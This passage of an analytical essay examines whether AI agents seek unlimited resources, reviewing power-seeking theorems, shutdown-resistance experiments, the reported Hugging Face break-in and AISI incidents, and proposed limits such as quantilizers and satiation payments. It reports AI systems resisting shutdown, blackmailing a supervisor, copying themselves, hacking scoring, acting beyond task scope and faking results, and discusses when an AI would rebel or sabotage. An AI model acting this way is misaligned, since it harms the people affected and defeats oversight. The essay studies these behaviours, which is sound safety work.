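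The fork also leaves out the risk of failure. Suppose that going right means resisting people who want to shut the agent down, and that this resistance succeeds with probability p and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. If the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that a maximiser goes right falls from 0.75 to 0.75 × p. When p is 50%, it goes right only 37.5% of the time, and p must be above two-thirds for it to go right more often than not. So the tendency to keep options open is strong when doing so is safe, but can disappear when it requires resistance that might fail.

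The agent must also be able to reach the outcomes on the right. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have taught it to prefer the rooms beyond. An algorithm that explores better can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that the algorithms people find most useful will also be the easiest to redirect, and so the most likely to train agents that seek power.

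They say their results don't show that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and aren't a cause for concern if the AI shares human interests. It also matters whether a change of values changes the outcome the agent aims for or only its next action. For example, an agent that picks a destination at random may have to drive well to get there, while one that turns the steering wheel at random will probably crash.

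### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems support a much weaker claim than the one people need them for. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it. The claim that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still. For example, he says the money from robbing a bank would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

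Turner and colleagues partly accept this limit. They prove results about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also assume an agent that behaves optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, conditions far from those of any real AI system.

The bank example offers only limited reassurance about AI. Thorstad refuses to rob the bank because his values count against it, and the theorems can't show whether an AI would have such values. He probably also refuses partly because he has little need for the money. Someone with a steady salary can resist robbing a bank with fairly ordinary scruples, but a starving person might need stronger ones. An AI's restraint could likewise depend on both how much it cares about people and how much it still wants.

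Thorstad's second objection is that counting end states leads to odd results. Suppose designers replace shutdown with a place he calls Dreamland, which has no way out and many harmless states where the agent does something like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine end states and the road to the right still leads to three, the best of the twelve will be in Dreamland three times in four. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents should go there.

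A defender could reply that no sensible agent would be fooled, because one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it undermines the original count. If nine similar states should count as one, so should three similar states on the right, and a maximiser would be equally likely to go either way.

The defender might then argue that the states on the right do differ in ways that matter to most agents, since an agent that stays switched on can make paperclips, cure diseases or write novels. That seems right, but it relies on a view about what AI systems are likely to value. This argument is close to Omohundro's original one, that almost any goal takes matter and energy, and the theorem adds little to it.

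### Whether anyone draws an AI's values at random

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent will do. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of arrangements that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent with a reasonable, if imperfect, moral education.

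Suppose developers want an AI to accept shutdown at the fork, and their training gives it the intended values 95% of the time but otherwise assigns the values to the four end states at random. The AI then goes right, avoiding shutdown, in three-quarters of the remaining 5%, or 3.75% of all cases. If training failed half the time, the figure would be 37.5%. The theorems help to explain what happens when training fails, but we can't use them to work out how often it fails.

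Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Someone worried about catastrophe could add that one sufficiently capable system in a thousand with dangerous values might be enough to cause one. The reply to Thorstad is then a claim about how reliable training is, and evidence from real systems is more relevant to that claim than the number of possible arrangements.

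The philosopher Gallow makes a different challenge in *Instrumental Divergence*. He grants that an agent's basic desires might be random and asks what rational choice would then favour. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance and another towards keeping one's present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a third bias, towards preserving options, and thinks that little else follows from so few assumptions.

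A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. An agent can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best of the three options only about 29% of the time, rather than a third. Its value is the average of two outcomes, which tends to fall near the middle, so it is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. This bias is real but slight, and it falls far short of a reason to take over the world.

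Gallow's second bias is also open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If that is right, Gallow has conceded too much to Bostrom and Omohundro, who both expect agents to protect their goals from change.

An agent might not need to disempower people to preserve its options, either. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. That may be true for an agent that values company or trade. But people can also switch an agent off, which would remove all its options, so an agent that expected this might preserve more options by disempowering them.

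The bias against leaving things to chance could also either encourage or discourage seeking power. An agent that controlled the world would depend less on other people's decisions. But trying to gain that control would be a gamble unless the agent was already strong enough to be nearly sure of winning.

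## Whether today's AI systems stop at enough

Nobody can yet observe the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but existing systems offer some evidence on their second premise, that an advanced AI would never stop trying to get more. Most of this evidence comes from tests of something else, such as hacking skill or obedience to a shutdown command, so it is easy to read too much into it.

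Suppose someone asks an agent for ten paperclips. An agent that has six and works all night on the other four is persistent. An agent that has ten, has no real doubt that they meet the request and makes an eleventh is acting as if it were insatiable. An agent that takes wire from a neighbour's shed, believing the shed belongs to the agent's owner, has misjudged the scope of its task. All three may use more wire than anyone wanted, but only the one that makes an eleventh paperclip supports the premise that AI has no notion of "enough". A test can distinguish persistence from insatiability only if the agent can reach ten.

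### Keeping two numbers near their targets

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models four tasks that they could easily overdo:

- Keep one quantity near a target while random changes push it up or down, much as a body keeps its temperature steady.
- Keep two such quantities near their targets.
- Divide a limited harvest between two goals, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before.
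- Harvest food that grows back, without taking so much that it stops growing.

The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, it received the new numbers and a reward.

With one target, both models largely succeeded. With two, they often began well and then pushed one quantity far past its target. The table shows part of a run by GPT-4o mini:

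| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 301 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 98 | 0 | 320 | 0 | 10,657 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

The model kept A close to its target throughout these steps. At step 99, A was six units short and the model added exactly six, while B was almost 11,000 units too high.

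The reward shrank as a quantity moved away from its target in either direction, so an agent that maximised its reward would have kept both quantities steady. GPT-4o mini lost reward with every unit it added to B. Its behaviour resembles a paperclip maximiser's, but skilled pursuit of the score doesn't explain it.

The harvest-dividing task produced a different mistake. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its ten units per step fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the first goal from step 11 on. It finished with 1,076 units for the first goal and 154 for the second. If each goal's value were the square root of its total, that result would be worth about 45, compared with about 50 for an even split. More was always better in this task, so the model was right to keep harvesting, but it neglected the second goal. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, though some runs still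 went wrong.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that both models failed systematically with two targets, though some trials went well to the end. They give examples of failures but no totals or overall failure rate. The work began largely at a hackathon in early 2025.

### Greed or repetition

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. When a model becomes confused, it may default to assuming that more is better, since reinforcement learning usually rewards more of something. Developers may also have trained it on rewards that are added together, so a gain on one goal can make up for any loss on another. A long, dull task may also push its internal state towards erratic behaviour, somewhat as boredom or stress can in people.

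They also suggest that the models copy themselves. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and after 30 steps much of the text it is continuing consists of its own earlier moves. A person asked to continue the series 15, 20, 25 would say 30 without wanting a larger amount. A model that repeats "add five" for 60 steps will accumulate 300 units if the random changes cancel out. The same habit did little harm in the food task, where GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting two, three and four units in turn while plenty of food remained.

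Other experiments support this explanation. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that agents drifted from their goals partly because they became more prone to matching patterns as the record of their actions grew. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents that had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits kept to this goal well under pressure, but they often drifted when they took over the records of weaker agents that had drifted. The newer agents had no obvious reason to want what the weaker ones had pursued, so copying is the simplest explanation.

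Repetition doesn't fully explain this behaviour, however, because it should also make models run away when they have only one target. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the repetition hypothesis but leaves open why only tasks with several goals go wrong. One guess is that a model with one target makes small, varied corrections, which leave no pattern to copy.

BioBlue is the closest thing here to evidence of unlimited wants, because the models reached their targets and then went far beyond them. But it is weak evidence for the premise, because Yudkowsky and Soares fear an agent that plans well and always has a use for more, and these models planned badly. The results are more worrying for anyone who hopes that stating a limit is enough, since an agent that overspends a $500 budget costs its owner the same amount whether it does so from habit or from a desire for more.

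*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, lists as related work a gambling study by Lee and colleagues that is harder to classify. Language models playing slot machines went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. One pattern was chasing losses, but a gambler who does this may only want to get back to where they started, so the models could have been persistent rather than insatiable. To tell which, one would need to know what they did after reaching the targets they had set.

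### A model that had to make money

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly. It compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback, where the reward comes from people's judgements of the answers. Its hypothesis was that the first kind would pursue more instrumental goals, because they learn from whatever achieves the objective, including methods a person would have marked down. In one early result, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself.

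The result is much better evidence of how an agent pursues a goal than of how much it seeks. Extra copies could help an agent that needed $100 as well as one that sought all the money in the world, and the goal "make money" has no stopping point. A better test of the premise would set a target of $100 and check whether the agent kept copying itself after earning it.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because training on human feedback usually involves it too, and o1 differed from earlier models in other ways, such as reasoning at length before answering. If the difference is real, though, it is a further reason to doubt that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agents would gather only what they need.

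### Shutting a model down before and after it finishes

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether 13 models would let someone switch them off in the middle of a task. They gave the models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

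When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar but stricter test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied at once in 7% of 1,000 episodes when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it was instructed to allow it. Once the researchers made clear that shutdown came before the maths, it complied in 100% of episodes, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes each.

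Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, which the DeepMind team confirmed by trying them. So compliance depends heavily on the exact wording. A perfect score in 1,000 episodes also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted once in every 1,000 episodes on average would still have a 37% chance of showing no resistance in a test of that size.

Gemini's written reasoning also contained signs of confusion about scope. In 33% of the episodes where it received no advance warning and failed to comply, this reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of failures after a warning. A model confused in this way may fail to comply without intending to resist shutdown.

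The DeepMind team's last experiment comes closest to testing for "enough". The team let the models finish the maths and submit their answers before asking them to shut down. All three models complied every time. An agent with an insatiable want would still have had a use for more running time, and would have complied only if it wanted to obey even more. These models resisted when shutdown would have left a task unfinished and complied when it was done, as we would expect if they were persisting with the task.

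Thorstad gives more reasons not to infer a catastrophe from Palisade's results. The results come from one study of one task, the models did no significant harm, and the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4. I find the point about harm less reassuring after the incidents of July 2026, but those incidents weren't attempts to avoid shutdown.

In another well-known test, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that models do such things because they have learned from human writing how people bargain when they are cornered. On that view, the blackmail doesn't require the model to have a goal of its own, let alone an unlimited one, though it would harm the supervisor just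 as much.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI at first said the agents did it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent investigators, whose findings suggest a slightly different motive. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that some of the problems were impossible. About 1,200 agents worked together to find answers that would fool the automated scoring, and the attack became part of their research into how the scoring worked.

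On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, a goal that can be fully met. But the problem was impossible and no honest answer would have passed, so they had no legitimate way to reach that goal and stop. The incident is strong evidence of persistence and reward hacking, but it can't show whether the agents would have continued after passing.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the behaviour "absurd-maximizing" and says it fulfils old predictions. The phrase fits the effort involved, since breaking into a company is an absurd way to pass a test. But an agent with limited wants can go to the same excess, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips.

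Some of the agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. One tried to delay, but the others apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail. This fits badly with the idea that each agent wanted above all to survive. It also means the group could keep going when an individual agent stopped, much as a company does when an employee resigns.

The evidence about the rogue agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions. OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators relied on AI models to read the enormous records, and METR's chief scientist called the resulting analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

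Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

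AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* explains that AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone and that the task was nearly impossible. AISI found the agents more persistent than it had expected, and couldn't be sure when they understood that they were acting in the real world. The incident therefore combines persistence with possible confusion about scope. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the actions as "beyond the remit of their task", which is a judgement about scope rather than appetite.

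Anthropic's review of its own tests shows how differently agents can behave in similar circumstances. The company examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations after a configuration error let them onto the internet. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes what each model did when signs appeared that the target was real:

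- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking.
- Mythos 5 recognised it too, but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation.
- A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thought it had already gone too far.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of persistence, because it continued even though it understood correctly where it was. Mythos 5 was mistaken about scope, perhaps because that belief let it continue. The research model stopped before finishing, so it must have given some weight to something besides the task. One incident per model is far too few to show that newer models are safer.

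Impossible tasks may put particular pressure on a model. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that internal activity associated with desperation helped cause a model to cheat when it repeatedly failed software tests. A want that grows with failure and disappears with success is very different from one that success can never satisfy, though the difference doesn't help someone whose server has already been hacked.

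### Agents that do too little

Many agents fail by doing too little rather than too much. In BioBlue's food task, one of the two models let the supply build up and then harvested less than it should have. Pihlakas and colleagues also mention a trial with two targets in which a model stopped correcting either of them.

In Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. Schmied and colleagues found that language models explore too little and tend to repeat the actions they have seen most often.

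Faking a result is another way of doing too little. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving made-up results. An agent that invents the outcome of an experiment can look finished without doing the work, so it may stop long before a conscientious worker would.

These failures are some evidence against the idea that current systems pursue every goal as far as possible, but they don't show that the agents have a healthy sense of "enough". A vending-machine agent that forgets to order drinks hasn't decided that it has made enough profit. If a model that adds 325 units too many because it lost track of its task isn't insatiable, then adding too few for the same reason isn't a sign of satisfaction. Several of the failures also come from models that developers have since replaced, and better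 models will presumably forget fewer orders.

### Jobs that are never finished

Persistence is least troubling when an agent can finish its task, such as booking a hall for Saturday. Keeping a company's costs down is a task with no end, so an agent that won't stop until its work is done would have no reason to stop.

This affects how reassuring the DeepMind team's results are. One commenter on their post distinguishes a narrow reason for resisting shutdown, that it would prevent the task at hand, from a general tendency towards self-preservation. The narrow reason is enough to explain the results, and it disappears when the task is complete. Another commenter replies that the narrow reason is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that a model that reasoned further would find it applied to many more tasks. An agent whose job is to keep costs down would always have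 the narrow reason, because its task is never complete.

The hedge-fund agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* had a job that no amount of profit would complete. Their steadiness would suit an employer who wants a reliable fund manager. But *Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that agents which hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct, and that deceptive agents are currently less of a risk because they can't pursue goals over long periods. As agents become more reliable, they should get better at keeping within a limit if their instructions contain one, and at carrying on indefinitely if not.

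## Whether "enough" can be built into an AI system

An agent that works until its task is done will stop only if the task can be finished. Users could put a limit in every instruction, but they will sometimes forget, and they may not know what limit to set. Designers have therefore tried to build limits into the system by changing how an agent chooses between plans, how long it trains, what goal it pursues and what earns it a reward. A more recent proposal leaves the system's preferences unchanged and satisfies the ones that require few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such limit to fail in a very capable system, and they doubt that companies would want one.

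### Choosing at random from the better plans

A satisficer accepts any plan above its threshold, so it may pick a ruinous plan as readily as a modest one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer that chooses more safely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer needs a trusted source of plans, such as a record of what people in its position would do and how often. It ranks those plans by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction, q, keeping the relative odds the plans had in the source.

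Suppose a factory manager who wants more paperclips is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans. One of them would make the most paperclips but poison the town's water, which the utility function doesn't include. The manager has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that plan, while a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 chooses at random from the 100 plans that would make the most paperclips, so its chance is 1 in 100.

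A quantilizer never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as its source does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the source's, or 100 times when q is 0.01, whatever the utility function leaves out. But this limit helps only if the source very rarely chooses harmful plans. If the manager would poison the water one time in 50, the quantilizer could do it every time and stay within the limit.

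The agent may also still have a goal that no number of paperclips would satisfy. Taylor's rule limits how hard the agent searches for ways to get them, but doesn't give it a point at which it has enough.

Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. Suppose a trading program makes one trade a day, and the market crashes only if it makes a particular reckless trade three days in a row. The human traders it learns from make that trade on 1% of days, so if their choices are independent, their chance of causing a crash over three days is one in a million. If the reckless trade has the highest expected utility, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 makes it every day and causes a crash. The limit on harm is 100 times the human level for one trade, but 100³, or a million times, for three, which is too high to rule out even a certain crash.

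The program could instead choose a whole three-day plan from the best 1% of such plans, which would bring the limit back to 100. It would then need to know how often people would follow each plan from start to finish. Nobody has such a record for a job that takes years. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the more general question of where trusted sources would come from.

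*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, the designer wanted a simulated robot to stay upright and hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. An agent that maximised the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned from the higher-scoring human attempts and did what the designer wanted better than the maximiser in all three games. In two of the games, they did somewhat worse than an agent that imitated all the human attempts, but in the hopping game, the quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did much better than that agent.

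Carey also showed that the guarantee needs a ceiling on how good the unmentioned effects of a plan can be. Suppose half of a manager's plans do 1,000 units of unmentioned good and half do 1,000 units of harm. The manager's effects average to zero, but if the plans that make the most paperclips are all harmful, a quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. This could be a serious problem for an AI that runs a large business, where ordinary decisions may do a lot of good or harm.

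### Stopping the search early

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 100 plans from the trusted source and take the best one. This, too, chooses no plan more than 100 times as often as the source would. Developers do something similar with language models, called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, and a reward model, a program trained to predict what people prefer, picks the one it scores highest.

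Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search becomes more intensive. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. As they optimised answers for a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose at first and then fell.

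For best-of-n sampling, they found that the true score follows the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would normally write. The distance grows slowly with n, because d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the results look like this:

| Answers compared (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
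|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

With these values, comparing a million answers gives a worse result than comparing a thousand. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, making the true score level off sooner without improving the best score the model could reach. The larger model's true score didn't start to fall any sooner than the smaller one's, which is mildly reassuring, but both models were very small by today's standards.

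The same pattern appeared in later experiments with more realistic training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

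Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. This reduced the fall to about 16 points in the science experiment. The peak stayed roughly the same, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have done better than one who used this method and carried on. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so developers don't use it for everything.

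Some training runs never improve the model enough to be worth continuing. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model training on legal questions got 50% of a test right at step 15 of 476, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Its proxy score rose throughout, and it learned to use more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training score held at 0.50 while the share of answers it got exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

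*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why the curve can take different shapes. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so searching harder does no damage. Damage occurs when the proxy overrates the particular answers that a harder search finds. The paper cites work by Khalaf and co-authors in which quality may improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

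Developers therefore have to measure quality during each run. A method called *EvalStop* (2026) ends training when scores on a separate test fall several times in a row, and keeps the best version. In simulations, it cut short only 1.5% of healthy runs. But it would end a run that was about to recover, and the separate test is only a proxy for quality.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round helps less than the one before. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how good a result developers can get from limited preference data, which might eventually help them decide when to stop.

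Early stopping is useful, but it limits only the training. A model whose training stops at step 240 may already have goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, and may plan as hard as it can to achieve them. Stopping early makes the model less likely to have learned to fool its judge, though it doesn't give the model a limited goal, such as making ten paperclips and no more.

### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

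Jobst Heitzig proposes building the limit into the AI's goal. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, he argues that nobody will ever define human welfare well enough for a powerful AI to maximise it safely, so a powerful AI shouldn't maximise anything. In his lab's designs, the user sets a range for the expected result, and the learning algorithm looks for any way of acting whose expected result falls within that range.

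Someone who wants ten paperclips might ask for an expected number between 9 and 11. That range would rule out a plan for a trillion paperclips, which a satisficer with a threshold of nine would accept. Users of Heitzig's design also set a desired chance of success well below 100%. An agent that needs to be only 95% sure it has made the paperclips has no reason to keep recounting them.

Restricting the expected number of paperclips to a range would still allow a gamble with a tiny chance of making a vast number. The user can rule that out by also requiring a 95% chance that the actual number is between 9 and 11. But a plan to seize a steelworks to make exactly ten paperclips meets both requirements. Bostrom's reply to people who would ask for 95% certainty also applies here, since nothing guarantees that the agent will choose a sensible method.

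Several commenters objected to the approach. One repeated the argument that any agent that nobody can exploit must be maximising some utility function. Heitzig answered, much as Grace does, that how the agent actually chooses matters.

Another commenter said the real problem is goals that differ from ours, since a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things we don't care about would be no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive if an AI turned only a tenth of the world into paperclips. That is a good reason to prefer an agent with a limit, but only if the agent leaves the other nine-tenths fit to live in.

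Heitzig had also seen no formal argument that non-maximising agents would be as likely to seek power as maximising ones. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly provides one, because it covers a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable outcomes. A range-seeking agent that chose at random could also tend to keep its options open. Its designers would need to add a preference for the mildest acceptable plan, which requires some way of measuring mildness. Heitzig calls giving up maximisation necessary but not sufficient for safety, and wants to prevent any agent, human or AI, from gaining too much power.

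### Rewards that pay for returning to a set level

A homeostatic reward is given to an agent for bringing a need back to a set level, much as eating relieves hunger. The language models in BioBlue overshot targets of this kind, but they had received no special training for the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents from scratch on a homeostatic reward and gave some of them an easy way to cheat.

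In the first task, an agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. Metoyer squared the three needs and added them up, giving a starting total of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent was rewarded by the amount this total fell and penalized by the amount it rose, so over a whole attempt it could never get more than 0.75 from its needs. Reaching the goal added a reward of up to 1, which was larger the sooner the agent got there.

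Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earned the full 0.75 at once, but the agent could earn more by also doing the task. An attempt that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal.

Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task, but only two did with it. In a second task, the button reduced successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none.

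These agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than an agent choosing at random would, so they hadn't simply become addicted to it. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that they failed to learn the task rather than that they learned to cheat. He suggests, but hasn't tested, that an agent pressing buttons at random already collects most of the 0.75, so it can learn little more from the reward for its needs, and that the occasional success is hard to detect among the many small rewards for pressing.

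Penalizing the agent for each press solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. All 20 runs learned the task with a penalty of 0.1, but only three did with a penalty of 0.01. The homeostatic reward also helped when the agent couldn't cheat. All 20 runs learned the task with it, compared with 11 of 20 with only the reward for reaching the goal.

Metoyer used two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. His agents couldn't plan a takeover or anything else far beyond the grid, so the experiment can't show what a capable AI would do with a limited reward. But it does show that limiting the reward may not produce the behaviour the designer expects. The penalty for using the button also worked because Metoyer knew where the button was. Developers of a large system may not know all the ways it can earn its reward without doing the work.

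### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* assumes that training will leave AI systems with some wants that nobody intended. Many of these may take little to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score, for example, developers can give it one. The proposal compares this to feeding people so they don't have to steal.

Developers would first find out what payment is enough:

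1. They choose a task like the ones the AI will do in use.
2. They decide what the AI gets if they catch it misbehaving, such as an average reward or nothing.
3. They offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If it loses the gamble, it gets what it would get for misbehaving.
4. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
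5. They repeat this with other tasks, then keep paying the AI as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

An AI with no other unintended wants would then be like the nearly satisfied agent in the takeover calculation, and should rebel only if its chance of success is above 99%. That threshold falls if the AI doubts that developers will keep giving it what it wants. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance that they will, it should rebel whenever its chance of success is above about 59%.

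The post reports a small trial on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model had to answer a history question and could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first run, Claude reluctantly chose the donation. The author admits this version was flawed, because the donation was guaranteed to be at least as good as the gamble. In the second run, with the offer corrected, Claude said it had no such wants and declined to choose.

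Two conversations can't establish what Claude wants, or whether it wants anything. In a summary of its reasoning, Claude denied being a secret reward-seeker, and the author thinks it may have seen such wants as something to deny. In the transcript, Claude chose the Against Malaria Foundation, but the author reports giving the $55 to another charity, GiveDirectly. The discrepancy may be a slip in the write-up, but a scheme that depends on trust needs developers to pay exactly what they promised.

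Redwood Research identifies three ways the scheme could fail even if developers find the right payment. The AI may have other wants that are expensive to satisfy, it may be very confident of winning, or it may not believe that developers will pay. Redwood Research doesn't claim that the scheme would work for an AI far more powerful than humanity.

The first of these is particularly awkward. Suppose 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power. Once it has its scores, only the desire for power still gives it something to pursue. It might never attempt a coup, because it would be reluctant to risk losing those scores, but it could have more time for small acts of sabotage that nobody was likely to notice.

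Payment could also make an AI less useful. An AI that tries again after its code has failed ten times may give up sooner if it already has its reward. Developers could train it to work harder, but the post warns that this might cause "hedonic adaptation", where the old payment no longer satisfies it. Something similar happens to a company whose aspiration level rises after every good year.

The scheme might still improve some work. An AI that is sure of a good score has less reason to fake one, which matters most for work that people find hard to check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test with impossible problems. If they had been sure that an honest attempt would earn a passing score, they might have had no reason to investigate the scoring. Nobody has tested this, but testing it would be much more informative than offering Claude a donation.

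### Whether a lazy AI would stay lazy

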